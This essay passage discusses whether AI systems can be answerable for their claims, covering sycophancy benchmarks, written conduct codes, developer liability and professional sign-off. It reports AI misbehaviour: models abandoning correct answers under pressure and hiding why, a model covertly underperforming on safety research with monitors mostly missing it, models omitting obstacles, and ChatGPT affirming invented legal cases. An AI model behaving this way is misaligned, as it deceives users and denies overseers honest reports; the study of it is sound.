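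In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that a reinforcement learner is not truly morally responsible for what it does. A learner that values only cheese can choose grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but not knowingly and competently. It also can't use what it learns to replace the aims that its designers or its biology gave it. Sripada adds that people may be reinforcement learners too. If they are, hospitals would still have good reasons to hold case reviews, so being answerable to a professional body can't depend on being something other than a reinforcement learner.

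Sarma's best example is a recording and a witness that both produce the sentence "The defendant was at the scene". Only the witness has a duty to be truthful, so identical words don't imply identical standing. The example doesn't show that artificial systems could never acquire such duties, and *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* proposes a framework for engineering normative commitments in such systems. Sarma also accepts that outside observers can establish that the required mechanism is absent but never that it is present, so on that view even years of perfect behavior would not show that a model has it.

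### How models respond to challenge

An answerable speaker should change an answer when a challenger provides good evidence and keep it when the challenger provides none. Some tests of sycophancy measure only how often a model changes its answer, so they penalise honest correction. *FIGS* (2026) applied an older benchmark of this kind, SYCON, to 55 conversations in which the user gave GPT-5.6-Luna valid new evidence. SYCON recorded a flip in 25 conversations, although changing position was the right response. It recorded no flip in nine others where the model steadily accommodated the user without formally changing sides. FIGS's own judge found 20 failures in the 55 conversations, but none was a failure to update.

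In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of change separately in four small open models. When a model's first answer was right, the simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" When the first answer was wrong, the user supplied a reference note with supporting evidence. In another version, the user presented the note's contents as their own opinion. The figures are averages over four sets of questions.

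| Model | Abandons a right answer under pressure | Corrects a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrects it when the user states the evidence as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3 was much better than the others at resisting pressure and only slightly worse at using evidence. All four models gave the same evidence less weight when it was presented as the user's opinion. That could be sensible caution about the source, but a colleague at a case review would expect a doctor to consider an argument whoever made it. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which labelling a source as an expert could move open models towards the source's answer whether or not it was correct.

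Larger commercial models also vary. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven of them in about 760,000 replayed conversations. Most of the tests used 240 short moral dilemmas. After the model gave a verdict, the user either stated the opposite opinion with some confidence or mildly questioned the verdict without offering another. The researchers then deleted the user's comment and reran the conversation to see how often the model would have changed its verdict anyway. The table shows how many percentage points the comment added to the rate of changed verdicts.

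| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User only questions the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

A developer who tested only one kind of challenge could therefore pick the wrong model. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts under either kind. Averages also hide the hardest cases. On ten dilemmas where Claude Sonnet 5's own verdicts were divided, it changed its verdict 91.7 points more often when the user gave an opinion than when the user made no comment. Some change is reasonable when a question is finely balanced, but an unsupported opinion should rarely decide the answer.

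The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where a changed answer can be wrong. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any new work. When the researchers inserted a worked solution into the model's earlier turn, it could keep the model from changing a wrong answer as well as a right one, because the model stood by its reasons without checking whether they were sound.

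Answerability also requires a speaker to give its real reasons. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) tested six models on seven datasets by inserting text that endorsed a wrong answer. When models switched from a correct answer to the wrong one, they were confident in it, and their explanations rarely mentioned the text that had caused the switch. Similarly, a doctor who changed a diagnosis because a senior colleague disagreed, but told reviewers that the scan had persuaded her, would mislead them even if her new diagnosis was right.

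Some tests challenge the norm itself. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) put 90 philosophical challenges to eight configurations of seven models. One challenge cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue that a commitment to avoiding harm is only a story a mind tells about itself. The share of answers that conceded at least part of the argument ranged from 23.3% for Nemotron 3 Super to 86.7% for Ministral 8B, but complete concessions were rare, at 12.2% or less for every model. A participant in a norm should concede part of a good argument, so the higher figures may include some reasonable replies. An AI judge scored the answers. People who scored a sample agreed with it 77.6% of the time on whether the model had conceded anything, and agreed with one another about as often.

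Models also seldom volunteer a correction. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on wrong answers that they could identify as wrong when asked separately. The highest retraction rate was 26%, from Llama 3.1 8B on one of two datasets, and the lowest was 1.5%. When the models did retract an answer, it was wrong in 77–99% of cases. They already knew enough to retract many more wrong answers, so preference training might elicit this behaviour.

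Ma and colleagues tried a version of this with direct preference optimisation. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B only to keep right answers under pressure, it gave in 32.9 points less often on a fact-checking task, but it also corrected wrong answers about 50 points less often when given evidence. Training on examples of both behaviours worked better, improving both in nine of the sixteen combinations of model and dataset. After this combined training, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 46.9 points less often and used evidence 13.5 points more often on questions about little-known people and things.

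That success counts against the idea that training a model on approval must make it agreeable. It also shows why developers need preference data in which the better answer to a challenge is sometimes to give way and sometimes to stand firm. Raters can label such data correctly only if they can tell which challenges are sound, which again depends on their competence.

### Training from written professional norms

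Developers have begun to describe professional conduct directly, instead of relying on raters to recognise it. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to consider how an ethical, conscientious and capable professional would act in its place, then adjust for the differences between itself and a human. The standards include doing careful work when nobody will check it and being honest about mistakes. One difference is that every copy of a model has the same parameters, so an error in judgement can recur in a huge number of conversations, whereas a doctor's error affects only her own patients.

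Anthropic also gives reasons for many of its norms and says it wants to know where Claude disagrees. This is closer to participation than a rubric is, because the model gets reasons it can cite and some opportunity to dispute them. But Anthropic decides whether an objection succeeds, and training on the document may affect which objections the model raises. A doctor who disagrees with a guideline can appeal to colleagues who neither wrote it nor trained her.

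Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct puts more weight on obedience. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the code requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well the code works. The company plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

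Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, tried to train honest self-reports by having a version of GPT-5 write a separate report on whether its answer had followed instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and an admission did not lower the reward for the answer. The reports often disclosed faults that the answers had concealed, and training made the reports modestly more honest. The method can't reveal mistakes the model hasn't detected, and the judge who rewards the report must be able to tell whether it is true.

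OpenAI's findings from November 2026 show that self-reporting still fails in ordinary work. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the prompt described the work as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had almost no gap. The poor work was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring.

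A professional with such doubts may object or decline, and OpenAI accepts that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many cases. But handing in poor work without comment gives colleagues no chance to answer the objection, and may make them think a method doesn't work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the company didn't find the exact cause, so its growth isn't evidence that preference data produced it.

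Later that month, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they were more likely to fail to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so the models could evidently report the obstacles but did not do so reliably by default. A model can improve on one professional norm while getting worse on another, and a user who sees only the finished work is more likely to notice an improper action than an unreported obstacle.

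### Who answers instead

If nobody can hold a chatbot to account, a person or company might answer on its behalf. Schlangen thinks organisations that deploy chatbots must take on the commitments the chatbots appear to make. Williams and Bayne describe Nickel's example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but her father is responsible for the request.

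The developer is the most obvious candidate, and governments have started to treat it as one. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. A court can serve as the forum in Bovens's account of accountability, but these suits mainly concern how OpenAI designed and marketed ChatGPT. They could change how the next version behaves without anyone defending or retracting a particular answer.

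Legislators have also proposed to make developers liable for what their models do. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would cover a model's unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That might help a company whose computers an AI agent had broken into, but a user who followed bad medical advice may not count as a third party. It can also be unclear who the developer is, since many companies adapt models that others have built. *The regulation of fine-tuning* examines when a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its legal provider under the EU's AI Act and takes on a provider's duties.

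Löhr doubts that companies can fill this role. He imagines a future version of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that keeps learning in its owner's home. The owner asks it to turn on the oven at six and comes back to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect and explain that the device is still learning. They didn't control what it did and can't say why, so Löhr thinks the owner has no grounds for blaming them. Amazon would still be responsible for a racist remark or a faulty order, but he thinks nobody would be responsible for most of what the device says.

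This gives the company too easy an excuse. Amazon chose to sell a device that makes unpredictable mistakes with ovens, and a law could hold it liable for them whatever the manual says, just as a hospital can be liable for a nurse's mistake. Löhr's objection is stronger when the owner wants an explanation instead of money, because an engineer may be able to describe how the system learns but not why it failed that evening.

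Williams and Bayne add that the father in Nickel's example decided what his daughter would ask for, whereas nobody at the developer chose the words of a chatbot's answer. They also cite a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. A chatbot composes too much of its answer to be merely relaying someone else's words, like an actor reading a script. But if it interprets what the company would want to say, it needs the same abilities and standing as any other speaker. These are good reasons to deny that the company made the claim, but people can answer for claims they didn't make, as a lecturer does when defending a diagram from a dead author's textbook.

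A professional who uses a chatbot at work can be answerable in this way. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case that Sarma discusses, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had said yes. The court fined him, the colleague who had signed the brief and their firm. Either lawyer could have looked the cases up. A lawyer who signs a brief adopts its claims and takes on the duty to support them with their own reasons, so it matters much less whether the model can explain how it arrived at those claims.

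This works only if the professional has enough time and knowledge to check. Sarma warns that employers may respond to faster AI systems by raising quotas, until reviewers check little more than whether an answer looks right. A doctor who approves 200 AI-written summaries a day would be answerable for all of them but able to defend only a few. Patients would know whom to blame but would be no safer. Employers could reduce the risk by limiting how many outputs one person may sign, or by accepting liability for errors that a rushed reviewer could not have caught.

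Someone who consults a chatbot at home has no professional to take responsibility for the answer. Schlangen says such users are left "holding the buck" without expecting it. Telling the model to name its sources doesn't fully solve this, because it can be wrong about those too. The lack of a responsible professional does least harm when users can test an answer quickly, for example by running code. A patient who asks whether two drugs are safe together can't safely test the answer. They can ask a pharmacist, who is answerable for the reply, but many people consult a chatbot because they can't reach a pharmacist or afford a doctor.
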